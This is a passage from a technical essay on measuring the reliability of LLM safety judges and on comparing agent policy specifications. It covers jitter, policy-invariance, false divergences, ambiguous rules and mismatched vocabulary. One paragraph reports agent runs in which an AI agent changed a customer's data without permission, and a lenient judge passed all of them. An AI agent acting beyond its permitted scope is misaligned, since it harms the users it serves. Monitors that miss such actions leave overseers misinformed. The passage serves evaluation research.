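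Jitter occurs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models judge each record of an AI agent's behaviour three times with the same prompt. Jitter ranged from 0.7% to 6.8%. At 6.8%, comparing a rule with an exact copy of itself on 1,000 cases would produce about 68 divergences.

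### Rewriting a policy without changing it

Weng and colleagues call a judge policy-invariant if its verdicts stay the same when the policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They started from a policy with six grounds for calling an agent's behaviour unsafe, such as helping with fraud or sharing a user's data without authorisation. Another model then rewrote the policy in three ways:

- It changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.
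- It replaced words with synonyms, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from".
- It moved exceptions from the middle of a rule to the front.

Three people checked whether each rewrite kept the strength of the obligation, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict and the level of risk that counts as unsafe. They accepted 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt, and the model redid the others until all three people agreed. The excess flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite, minus jitter, which is the share that change without one. For example, GPT-5.4 mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after an equivalent rewrite and 6.8% without one.

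The researchers also swapped a strict version of the policy for a lenient one. Under the strict version, sharing data is unsafe unless the user authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, sharing is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user didn't authorise it, or if there is significant harm.

| Judge | Jitter | Excess: sentence structure | Excess: synonyms | Excess: moved exceptions | Excess: all three | All flips, strict to lenient |
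|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model of the five, showed no excess flips after equivalent rewrites. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 9.1% for the smaller judges, but the results include a rate of 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after changes in sentence structure. That rate may not be stable, since it was 2.1% when the researchers later collected new data. DeepSeek's rate after rewrites that moved exceptions was still above 9% in the new data.

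In one of DeepSeek's flips, an agent had republished text from a public-health website. The judge approved this in all three runs with the original policy, and again with the passive-voice version. With the versions that used synonyms or moved the exceptions, it rated the same behaviour unsafe because the agent hadn't checked that it had permission to use copyrighted text.

### Do judges react to both kinds of change equally?

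In Weng and colleagues' data, switching from strict to lenient changed 33.9% of Gemini's verdicts even after subtracting jitter, more than three times as many as the equivalent rewrite that changed the most. For the other small judges, the ratio is between about 5 and 20. For this switch, the data don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

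But the switch was a large change. Under the strict policy, the judge must also call doubtful cases unsafe, while under the lenient one it should lean towards safe. The researchers also tried two smaller changes. One weakened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, which can alter the verdict a policy favours in doubtful cases. The excess flip rates for these ranged from −2.5% to 9.7%, similar to those for equivalent rewrites. Annotators found that 30% of these smaller changes had kept the meaning, which probably lowers the rates a little. So the claim of comparable strength is roughly right for small changes in content, which are what someone has to detect when comparing last year's rules with a light revision.

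The direction of the flips helps somewhat in telling a real difference between rules from an inconsistent judge. With identical prompts, a change from "safe" to "unsafe" is exactly as likely as the reverse, so random variation alone can't make most flips go the same way. Of the 516 flips after the switch from strict to lenient, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". But irrelevant wording can also make flips one-sided. When the researchers added version numbers and audit notes to the policy, 35 of 43 flips went towards "unsafe".

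A verdict that changes in the expected direction can still be wrong. ASSEBench, one of the two main benchmarks, has two human labels for each record, one by a strict standard and one by a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the labels match and ambiguous if they don't. The four small judges changed their verdicts on between 30% and 68% of the clear records when the policy changed, though one would expect most of those verdicts to stay the same. The strict policy may be stricter than the human labellers were, or the judges may have become harsher than the policy's text requires.

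Signal detection theory offers a way to describe such a shift. Suppose a judge flags 90% of violations and 20% of harmless actions under text A, and 80% and 10% under text B. The theory converts each rate to a position on a normal curve and takes the distance between the two positions as the measure of discrimination, d′:

d′ = z(share of violations flagged) − z(share of harmless actions flagged)

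This is about 2.12 for both texts, so the judge distinguishes violations from harmless actions equally well with either one, and only its threshold for objecting changes.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used this method on 13 models, giving them safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. The prompts had a larger and more consistent effect on how readily the models refused than on how well they distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. These models were answering users, not judging compliance, so the result only suggests how a policy's tone might affect a judge. Cases that both texts clearly permit provide an easy way to check for this effect. If the judge flags more of them under A than under B, A's wording has probably made it harsher in general.

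### The "unreasonable" flips

Weng and colleagues classify a flip as "unreasonable" if it occurs on a clear record after an equivalent rewrite. Such flips make up 18% to 43% of all flips for the small judges and 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares include jitter, the flips that would have occurred even with an unchanged policy. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips after equivalent rewrites, jitter alone could account for its 31%.

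The share also depends on the mix of tests. For DeepSeek, which had the highest share, two-thirds of the ASSEBench records were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent. A judge that flipped at the same rate on every test would therefore get a share of 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%, compared with DeepSeek's 43%.

The excess flip rates on clear records are more informative because they subtract jitter. They were 2.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini. The Gemini figure leaves out the many replies that a program couldn't read. So wording affects verdicts on clear records, but only by a few percentage points.

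### A protocol for repeated judgments

A person comparing two texts can measure jitter and sensitivity to wording at the same time as the difference between the texts. For each case:

1. Write several paraphrases of A and of B, and have people check that each keeps its meaning. Some should move the exceptions, and some should put A in B's layout or B in A's.
2. Get several verdicts from the judge under every version, each in a separate call.
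3. Calculate how often two verdicts under A differ, how often two verdicts under B differ, and how often a verdict under A differs from one under B.
4. Keep the divergence only if the A–B rate is clearly higher than both of the others.

Take the two email rules from the previous section, with A as the ban on messages the user hasn't read and B as the ban on embarrassing ones. With four versions of each rule and five runs per version, there are 20 verdicts per rule on each case. The results might look like this:

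| Case | "Forbidden" under A | "Forbidden" under B | Differ within A | Differ within B | Differ between A and B | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confirms a routine meeting without showing the user | 20 | 1 | 0% | 10% | 95% | yes |
| User writes a furious resignation letter for the whole company | 0 | 18 | 0% | 19% | 90% | yes |
| User dictates a birthday greeting but never looks at it | 9 | 0 | 52% | 0% | 45% | no |
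| User writes a teasing joke to a colleague | 0 | 8 | 0% | 51% | 40% | no |

The verdicts on each version help identify the cause. If the four versions of A produce 5, 4, 0 and 0 "forbidden" verdicts on the greeting, the judge is reacting to the wording, and comparing the versions may show which phrase is responsible. If each version of B produces two "forbidden" verdicts on the joke, the judge is undecided regardless of the wording, and the split is jitter.

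The fourth step needs the word "clearly" because, without a margin, it would only require the majority verdicts under A and B to differ, and "forbidden" shares of 55% and 45% would pass. Let a and b be the shares of "forbidden" verdicts under A and B. With many verdicts, the A–B rate exceeds the rate within A by (b − a)(1 − 2a) and the rate within B by (a − b)(1 − 2b). Both differences are positive only if a and b are on opposite sides of one half.

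Shuffling the labels is one way to set the margin. There are 70 ways to divide eight versions into two groups of four. If A and B were only paraphrases of each other, the real division would produce the largest gap in a given direction about once in 70 cases. Requiring the real division to have the largest gap would therefore still let through about 140 cases by chance in a search of 10,000.

The protocol takes 40 calls per case in this example, so it makes sense to use it only on cases where the first two verdicts differed. This will miss any real disagreement in cases where the first two verdicts happened to match.

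### Why most reported divergences may be false

False divergences can outnumber real ones when real ones are rare. Suppose a search covers 10,000 cases and the two texts differ on 1% of them, or 100. If the judge detects 90% of these, it reports 90 real divergences. If it also reports a divergence in 5% of the other 9,900 cases, that adds 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the 585 reported divergences are real.

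A false rate of 5% is plausible for a single pair of verdicts. Adding jitter back to the pooled excess rates in Weng and colleagues' data gives false rates between 4.3% and 8.7%, depending on the judge. At 8.7%, fewer than one in ten reported divergences would be real.

If π is the share of cases that truly differ, s the share of those that the judge detects and f the share of the rest that diverge falsely, then:

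share of reported divergences that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If the errors are independent, requiring two positive results replaces s with s² and f with f². The second check leaves 81 of the 100 real differences and about 25 false ones, so about 77% of the remaining reports are real. However, the search now misses 19 real differences instead of 10.

### Errors that repeat

Independence is a strong assumption. Running the same prompt again removes random errors, but not errors that recur every time, such as when the judge always misreads a phrase in A. If recurring errors cause half of the false divergences, about 254 false divergences remain after the second check, and only 24% of the remaining reports are real.

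*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* shows that a judge's errors can be stable. Its judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of the agent runs, so its frequent disagreements with the benchmark's scoring, described in the first section, were mostly not due to chance. To find out whether the judge or the benchmark was right, two people labelled 120 of the runs. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels imply that the judge passed a failed task in 39.9% of runs and failed a successful one in 1.8%. In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent had changed a customer's data when the policy didn't allow it. The judge passed all 11, and passed them again when given the policy document.

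A lenient judge like this one can also hide real disagreements, because if it approves a forbidden change under both texts, the comparison finds no divergence to check. A stronger model still passed 6 of the 11 runs. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. A simple program caught all 11 without a language model by checking only whether the task called for a change to the data and whether one had occurred. Where code can check part of a rule, it should do so instead of a language-model judge.

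Using a second model for the second check is better than reusing the first. Weng and colleagues compared which records different judges flipped on after equivalent rewrites. For every pair of judges, the records on which both flipped were less than 20% of those on which at least one did. They take this as approximate support for independence, but an overlap near 20% would be well above chance. If two judges each flipped on 10% of records independently, the overlap would be about 5%, and an overlap of 20% would mean that they flipped together more than three times as often. For two pairs the overlap was below 5%, so the choice of second judge probably matters.

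### Correcting the measured rate

Sometimes the aim is to estimate how often two texts disagree, without identifying each case. The measured rate m combines real and false divergences:

m = πs + (1 − π)f

Solving for the true rate gives:

π = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the example above, m is 5.85%, so π is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. Without the correction, the texts would appear to disagree almost six times as often as they do.

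Both error rates have to be measured in separate tests. Comparing A with its own checked paraphrases gives f, because any divergence there is false. To estimate s, one can make known changes to a copy of A and measure the fraction of affected cases the judge detects. The changes should include subtle ones, or the estimate of s will be too high.

When f is larger than the true rate, a small error in f can change the corrected rate a lot. If f is really 5.5%, the same measurement implies a true rate of 0.4%, and if f is 6%, the result is negative. An estimate of f from 1,000 comparisons has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to show that the texts differ. With 10,000 comparisons, the estimate of the true rate would be between roughly 0.3% and 1.7%.

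Lowering f helps more than measuring it precisely. If each report needs two independent positives, the measured rate in the example is 1.06% and the false rate is 0.25%, so small errors in f barely matter. It is still safer to measure the false rate by running the whole two-step check on paraphrases of one text than to calculate it by squaring f, because squaring misses errors that repeat. The error rates should be measured on the policy and the kind of cases under study. For example, GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest pooled excess flip rate of the four small judges under Weng and colleagues' first policy, at 1.1%, and the highest under their second, at 6.1%. If the judge errs mostly in one direction, each direction of disagreement also needs its own correction.

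### When disagreement between judges points to the rule

Some disagreement is the fault of the rule. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure this by the entropy of the verdicts from a panel of reasonable interpreters. If P(y) is the share of the panel that gives verdict y:

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With five judges and two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

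The researchers adapted 56 rules from an early version of Anthropic's constitution and had five models judge whether replies in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. Ambiguity is a likely cause when a rule is that vague, but some of the disagreement comes from ordinary mistakes. If each of the five judges independently made an error 13% of the time, they would disagree in about half of all cases, even if every case were clear.

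In a second experiment, which is a better test, He and colleagues told every judge to interpret a rule in the same way, for instance narrowly by its exact words or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, the judges generally disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such instruction. If judges agree once they are told which reading to use, the rule's text probably left that choice open.

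He and colleagues also had models rewrite ambiguous rules to reduce entropy. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, and its replacement only prohibited promoting or condoning them. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But an answer to a maths question that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change didn't think it substantially altered the meaning. Human checks on paraphrases can therefore miss the kind of difference that a search is meant to find.

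Rules can also be ambiguous about how they combine. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies constitutions that list principles meant to explain why people preferred one reply to another. Two executors applied the same constitution. One was a language model that read the whole list and picked a reply, and the other applied each principle separately and took a majority vote. They agreed 73% of the time, as mentioned in the first section, compared with 50% if they had picked at random. Clifford and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the lists, which don't specify which principle wins in a conflict. Rewriting weak principles and discarding poor ones raised agreement to 78%, so the text was at least partly responsible.

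Clifford and colleagues also compared different models' judgments of which reply a single principle favours. Judgments from different models agreed 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for judgments from the same model. Most of the disagreement between models therefore also occurs within a single model, and changing the model adds only about 7.5 percentage points. Dong and colleagues separate disagreement within and between raters for a similar reason.

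Persistent disagreement between judges is good evidence of an ambiguous rule if:

- each judge keeps its verdict across repeated runs and checked paraphrases;
- the judges agree on the facts of the case;
- both sides can point to words in the rule that support their reading;
- the judges agree once they all receive the same reading.

A disagreement is evidence about the judge if the judge misstates the facts, relies on a requirement that isn't in the text, or keeps changing its verdict on the same case. In Weng and colleagues' data, excess flips after equivalent rewrites were about as common on clear records as on ambiguous ones (3.3% and 4.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.7% and 3.3% for DeepSeek), so this instability is a poor guide to where people would disagree.

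Agreement between judges doesn't prove that a rule is clear, either. All five of He and colleagues' models tended towards broad readings, so they may agree on a case that would divide human readers. A sample of human verdicts can reveal such cases, although people find these judgments hard too. The two annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* read the same policy, met to align their criteria and then judged compliance again. They agreed on 74% of the runs, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31.

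## Do the two specifications mean the same thing by their words?

A consistent judge can still report a false difference if two specifications use the same word to mean different things. In the first section's example, "approved" may mean a general permission, such as "you can clear out the logs folder whenever you like", or permission for one particular deletion.

Suppose rules A and B both permit a deletion if the user has "approved" it. In A, "approved" means either a general permission or a specific yes, while in B it means only a specific yes. If the user gives a general permission on Monday and the agent deletes a log on Tuesday without asking, A permits the deletion and B forbids it. Anyone who treats "approved" as the same fact in both rules will miss this disagreement and conclude that the rules are identical.

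Now suppose B's author adds "or a general permission covers the file". The two rules then permit the same deletions. But a reader who applies B's narrower meaning of "approved" to both rules will think that only B permits Tuesday's deletion, so this time the shared word creates a false divergence.

The meaning of "approved" also affects which situations are possible. The table of sixteen cases ruled out four because an approval in this session is also an approval. If "approved" in A meant only a general permission, a user could say yes to one deletion without giving that permission. All sixteen cases would then be possible, and the rules would again disagree in three cases in each direction.

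### Four combinations of words and concepts

Shaw and Gaines (1989), in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, studied this problem in expert systems, which are programs built from the knowledge of specialists. Specialists in one field may share only part of their terminology, which leads to four cases:

| Case | Words | Concepts | Example in rules for agents | Effect if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
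| Consensus | same | same | "Read-only" means the same in both | none |
| Conflict | same | different | "Approved" means a general permission in one and a specific yes in the other | can hide or create a divergence |
| Correspondence | different | same | "Approved" and "confirmed" both mean a specific yes | creates impossible cases, such as a deletion that the user approved but didn't confirm |
| Contrast | different | different | One has a term for embargoed files and the other has nothing similar | part of one specification has no translation |

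Their method for telling the cases apart relies on examples instead of definitions:

1. The specialists agree on a list of items to describe.
2. Each specialist separately invents scales and rates every item on them. A program compares the ratings and ignores the names of the scales. Similar ratings indicate correspondence, and a scale without a match indicates contrast.
3. Each specialist rates the items again on the other's scales, without seeing the other's ratings. Similar ratings indicate consensus, and different ratings indicate conflict.

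In one study, two geographers rated 11 mapping techniques from 1 to 5 on the same 12 scales. On the scale from "interval data" to "nominal data", their ratings differed by a total of 4 points out of a possible 44, a match of 90.9%. On the scale from "requires no model" to "requires model", they differed by 23 points, a match of 47.7%. For example, they disagreed about whether probability mapping requires a model. When the researchers asked why, the explanation depended on what "model" means.

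The two specifications' writers could do the same with thirty short descriptions of deletions, each marking the ones that count as "approved". They shouldn't decide at this stage whether the agent may delete the file, because someone who wants a particular verdict may stretch the meaning of "approved" to get it.

A good match shows only that two terms sort these examples the same way. One geographer's scale for mathematical complexity matched the other's scale for computing load at 82.3%, and Shaw and Gaines attribute this to a correlation in the real world. Similarly, if every file the agent created in the thirty examples is in a temporary folder, "temporary" and "created by the agent" will look like the same concept. The examples should therefore include a user's file in that folder. The ratings can also be unreliable. The geographers' scales for whether a technique "honours data points"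 matched at 50.0% in one test and 86.5% in another.

### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal, roughly, if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of a word. His first example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. Distinguishing the two meanings resolves the dispute.

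Chalmers's test for less obvious cases is to ban the disputed word. The parties then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that captures part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute isn't wholly verbal; otherwise, it usually is.

Verdicts on a fully described action can show whether two specifications disagree. A's author and B's author could each consider this description: "On Monday the user wrote that the agent could clear out the logs folder at any time. On Tuesday the agent deleted a log without asking." Under the original rules, A's author permits the deletion and B's author forbids it, even though they agree about everything that happened, so the disagreement is real. After B's author adds the clause about general permissions, both permit the deletion, so the apparent difference was an artifact.

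A disagreement can be more than merely verbal even when the two specifications mean different things by a word. Chalmers notes that words often matter in laws and contracts, where the meaning of one word can determine whether somebody has broken the law. They also matter in constraint specifications, because a wider meaning of "approved" lets an agent delete more files.

A variant of the test replaces the disputed word with numbered terms. Here, approved₁ would mean a general permission or a specific yes, and approved₂ would mean only a specific yes. A solver can then compare the rules without treating the two meanings as one. The essay collection Read the Sequences recommends a stricter version that also bans short synonyms and newly invented words, and asks for a description of what an observer would see. For an agent's rules, the description would refer to messages, timestamps and file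 paths.

The replacement may contain another disputed word. If B's author defines approval as "a yes in the current session", the two authors may disagree about when a session ends and have to repeat the test on "session". Sometimes there is no replacement. If a language's only moral term were "good", banning that word would make a real moral dispute impossible to state. Chalmers expects such cases to be rare in English, but people writing a rule against "harmful" actions may find that their only substitutes are words like "damaging" or "dangerous". They would then have to compare their verdicts on examples.

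### Translating one vocabulary into the other

In a formal comparison, a mapping m translates each situation from A's vocabulary into B's. The disagreement region becomes:

D_m = {(s, a) : A(s, a) ≠ B(m(s), a)}

(If the specifications also describe actions differently, the mapping has to translate those too.)

A mapping is justified if something other than the verdicts supports it, such as a written definition, the code that sets a value, or an explanation from the rule's author. A divergence is an artifact if it disappears under any justified mapping, and real if it remains under all of them, as long as the judge is consistent and the situation is possible. If it disappears under some justified mappings but not others, the word also needs a clearer definition.

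Differences in units are usually the easiest to handle. Suppose A forbids payments above 500 dollars and B forbids payments above 50,000 cents. If a program compares only the numbers, A seems to forbid a payment of 1,000 that B permits. Converting A's amounts to cents removes this apparent disagreement. But converting units can also reveal a real one. If both rules limit files to 10 megabytes, but A counts a megabyte as 1,000,000 bytes and B as 1,048,576, a file of 10.2 million bytes is too large only for A.

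The same term can also differ in scope between the two specifications. "Working directory" may or may not include subfolders, and "delete" may or may not include overwriting a file with nothing. The remedy is to split the term into parts, such as "directly in the folder" and "in a subfolder", and state which parts each specification includes.

Differences in granularity are harder to handle, because one vocabulary can express distinctions that the other can't. Suppose B permits a deletion only within 30 minutes of the user's approval, while A records only whether the user approved. Translating from B to A just means dropping the time. Translating from A to B has no single correct result, because "approved" could refer to an approval of any age. The mapping should therefore go from the finer vocabulary to the coarser one.

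The difference in granularity also proves, without any search, that the rules disagree. With everything else equal, B permits a deletion 10 minutes after the approval and forbids it after 50 minutes. A must give both deletions the same verdict, so it disagrees with B about one of them. A missing concept has the same effect. Suppose B forbids deleting a file that has no backup but permits deleting an otherwise identical file that has one. If A has no term for backups, it must give both deletions the same verdict.

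Such differences arise even between close colleagues. In the geographers' study, four of one expert's scales all best matched a single scale of the other expert's, which ran from "local" to "global". Best matches don't have to be mutual, so a translation that works in one direction may fail in the other. In *An Analysis of Ontology Mismatches; Heterogeneity versus Interoperability*, Visser, Jones and colleagues classify similar problems in combining information from several sources. They separate mismatches in the concepts from mismatches in how each source expresses them. Renaming terms can fix a mismatch in expression, but not one in the concepts.

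Software catches only some of these problems. According to Racket's documentation, Margrave reports an error if two policies use the same name for relations with different numbers of arguments. This would catch the mismatch if one policy defined "approved" as a fact about a user and the other as a fact about a user and a file. But the documentation describes no check on meaning. If both policies define "approved" as a fact about a user and a file, one can count last year's approval and the other only today's without causing an error.

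### Choosing a mapping because it removes a disagreement

If B permits the action in at least one situation and forbids it in at least one other, some mapping will make B agree with A everywhere. The mapping only has to send every situation where A permits the action to one where B permits it, and every situation where A forbids it to one where B forbids it. It might absurdly translate an old file belonging to the user as a file that the agent created, and still leave no divergences. Finding a mapping that removes every disagreement is therefore no evidence that the specifications agree.

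*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a similar result about neural networks. Researchers sometimes conclude that a network carries out a particular algorithm because they can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps. The proof shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such mappings matched untrained language models to an algorithm with 100% accuracy. Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem, but the paper cites growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. If researchers allow more complex mappings, they have no principled way to decide how complex the mappings can be.

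It is sensible to give each term in a specification one translation and use it in every situation. "Approved" can't mean general permission in one case and specific permission in the next. This still leaves some choice. A team that has told its customers that its software enforces the written policy, for example, will be tempted to choose whichever reading makes that true. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof. People who dismiss a divergence between specifications as a difference in wording should meet a similar standard.

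It helps to write down the mapping and the reasons for it before the search begins. If a divergence later suggests changing the mapping, someone who hasn't seen that divergence can judge whether the definitions support the change. If the mapping changes, the whole comparison has to be run again, because the new mapping can remove one divergence and create others.

### Approving the vocabulary before the policy

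Vatsa and colleagues' policy generator, AutoCedar, settles the vocabulary before it writes any policy. A language model proposes the vocabulary in small pieces, such as a type of user, an attribute or an action. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece, and the approved pieces form the schema. Next, the system translates each requirement into a condition, which the reviewer must also approve. It uses these conditions to calculate which requests the policy must permit and which it may permit. The model then writes the policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler checks it against those limits.

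In the music-sharing example from the first section, band members may download tracks. A schema could give each user a role, such as "band member", but then a member of any band would be able to download the album. In Vatsa and colleagues' run, the model instead linked each track to its album, each album to a band and each band to its members, so only members of the album's band may download its tracks.

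If the reviewer had approved the schema with roles, no later check could have detected the mistake. Every later check uses the approved vocabulary, which can't distinguish a member of this band from a member of another.

The run handles "producer" with the same weakness. It records only whether a user is a producer, so someone who produced a different album could download the tracks. Vatsa and colleagues use this case to demonstrate a correction. If the reviewer decides the permission covers only the album's own producer, the system proposes a new attribute that links an album to its producer. The reviewer approves the attribute and the revised condition, and all other approvals stand. The system also proposes an addition to the schema whenever a condition needs a concept that the schema lacks.

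To test the vocabulary, the researchers took 316 requests, with expected decisions, from three sets of requirements. AutoCedar produced its own schemas and policies, as did direct generation, in which the same model wrote everything without AutoCedar's process. The researchers then checked whether each schema could express a request and, if so, whether the policy decided it correctly.

| Requirements | AutoCedar: expressed | AutoCedar: correct | Direct: expressed | Direct: correct |
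|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration (67 requests) | 58 | 58 | 47 | 42 |
| Conference management (41) | 31 | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| Healthcare (208) | 181 | 179 | 189 | 51 |
| Total (316) | 270 | 268 | 253 | 109 |

On the healthcare requirements, direct generation used a coarse vocabulary of generic resources and broad actions. This let it express slightly more requests than AutoCedar, but it lost distinctions that the decisions depended on. These requirements account for 138 of its 144 wrong decisions. On the other two sets, it correctly decided 58 of the 64 requests it could express, and its main weakness was that it couldn't express the other 44. The researchers translated the requests into each schema by hand, so the results depend partly on their judgment.

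In the separate test mentioned in the first section, direct generation matched the reference, or "gold", policy in 132 of 200 cases, and AutoCedar matched it in 178. Both methods received the correct schema, so the improvement came from the later steps and not from reviewing the vocabulary. Three of AutoCedar's runs didn't finish. In the other 19 failures, the policy stayed within its calculated limits, but the limits were wrong. In 16 of these, the limits required the policy to permit something that the gold policy forbids. In two, they ruled out something that the gold policy permits, and in one they did both.

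Vatsa and colleagues also showed 14 people excerpts from both methods' output without revealing which method produced them. The participants preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 comparisons, and one of their complaints about direct generation was that its schemas lacked fields needed to enforce the intended limits. But they judged finished work with a specific request in front of them and didn't take the reviewer's role, so the study doesn't show how often a reviewer would notice a problem like the "band member" role before any policy exists.

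## Could the situation occur in deployment?

Even with a consistent judge and a shared vocabulary, a divergence can be an artifact because the situation is impossible. But situations can be impossible in different ways. No software could make it true that a user approved a deletion today and has never approved it. A sandbox, which restricts where an agent can write, can keep the agent from creating files outside the working directory, but only while the sandbox works. It therefore helps to give each divergence one of four grades. The examples come from rules A and B, for a team that uses such a sandbox and has logs of past deletions:

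| Grade | Meaning | Example | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically impossible | The facts contradict each other | Case 2: the user approved the deletion in this session but has never approved it | A new definition of "approved" |
| Excluded by design | Part of the system prevents it | Case 3: the agent created the file, but the file is outside the working directory | A bug, a new setting or a new version |
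| Possible but unobserved | Nothing prevents it, but the logs don't contain it | Case 13: an old file in the working directory, which the user approved for deletion last month | One log entry |
| Observed | The logs contain it | Case 9: an old file in the working directory, which the user never approved for deletion | An error in the logs |

Logs can show that a situation is possible, but its absence from the logs is weak evidence that it's impossible, because a rare situation may not appear even in a long log.

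### Adding assumptions to a search

A domain assumption E describes which situations can occur. A solver that uses E looks for a solution to "E and A and not B" instead of "A and not B", and to "E and B and not A" instead of "B and not A". A random tester either discards inputs that break E or never generates them.

In the file-deletion example, the assumption that S implies P removed two of the six divergences. The sandbox suggests another assumption, that C implies I (a file the agent created is inside the working directory):

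| Assumptions | Divergences | Only A permits | Only B permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| S implies P | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| S implies P, and C implies I | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With both assumptions, B is uniformly stricter than A. Anyone who reports this result should also report that it depends on the sandbox.

Fisler and colleagues, who built Margrave, call such assumptions environment constraints. Their university grading policy was supposed to prevent students from assigning external grades, but Margrave found a request in which a student both receives one grade and assigns another. XACML allows several actions in one request, so the researchers added a constraint limiting each request to exactly one action and one resource. The only remaining violation involved a person who was both a student and a faculty member, and they excluded that combination with another constraint.

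Later, the researchers let relatives of faculty take courses and receive grades. Margrave then returned a case in which one person is both faculty and faculty family, which they say "can indeed happen" when two professors are married. They excluded this combination too. But married professors still exist outside the analysis, so the exclusion is safe only if the university's software never treats anyone as having both roles, as Fisler and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody has to check the surrounding program against the constraints, and the organisation's managers ultimately have to decide which roles may overlap.

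### Building valid inputs or filtering invalid ones

A random tester can enforce an assumption by generating inputs freely and discarding those that violate it. This is easy to program and works well if most inputs are valid. With the four facts in the file-deletion rules, only a quarter of random draws violate the assumption that S implies P.

The search takes much longer when the filter rejects nearly everything. If a fraction v of the candidates is valid, finding each valid input takes 1/v candidates on average. As calculated earlier, finding a one-in-10,000 disagreement with 95% probability takes about 30,000 valid inputs. If only one candidate in 1,000 is valid, the search has to test about 30 million candidates. At a millisecond each, that takes over eight hours, compared with 30 seconds if every candidate were valid. If a language model writes one candidate per second, it takes nearly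 a year.

The alternative is to build only valid inputs. A generator could choose S first and then set P to true whenever S is true. This discards no inputs, but it tests the same situations in different proportions. S is true in half of the inputs built this way, compared with a third of those that pass the filter.

Compiler testers have had to handle a particularly difficult validity condition. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. If a program does any of these things, a compiler may translate it into anything. The standard also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options. As in McKeeman's tests, two correct compilers can disagree about programs with either kind of behaviour.

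Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid both. McKeeman's system checked for broken rules after two compilers had given different results, but Csmith checks each program as it writes it:

1. It picks a random kind of code fragment from its grammar and picks again if that kind isn't allowed at this point.
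2. It fills in the fragment and checks whether it could cause undefined behaviour, for example by using a pointer to a variable that no longer exists.
3. If the check fails, it discards the fragment and keeps the rest of the program.

This is still filtering, but a failure means discarding only one fragment instead of a whole program. A guided search saves work in the same way when it redraws one condition at a time.

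Some problems appear only when the program runs, so Csmith also wraps arithmetic that might overflow in a function that checks the numbers first. In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

Strict rules for building inputs can also exclude useful inputs. Csmith could have guaranteed that its programs always finish, but only by restricting how they use loops. Yang and colleagues instead used a time limit to stop the roughly 10% of programs that apparently never finish. The same compromise suits constraint specifications. The generator can enforce the assumptions that are easy to build in, and a filter can reject inputs that violate the others.

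### Searching within plausible traffic

In driving, there is no list of rules that separates plausible traffic from implausible traffic. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, use a neural network trained on real driving instead. Their method, STRIVE, looks for traffic in which a self-driving car's planner, the software that chooses its path, causes or fails to avoid a collision:

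1. Take eight seconds of recorded traffic and keep the first two seconds fixed. The network represents the next six seconds of each vehicle's motion as a short list of numbers.
2. Adjust the numbers to bring another vehicle closer to the car, with a penalty for motion that the network considers unlikely.
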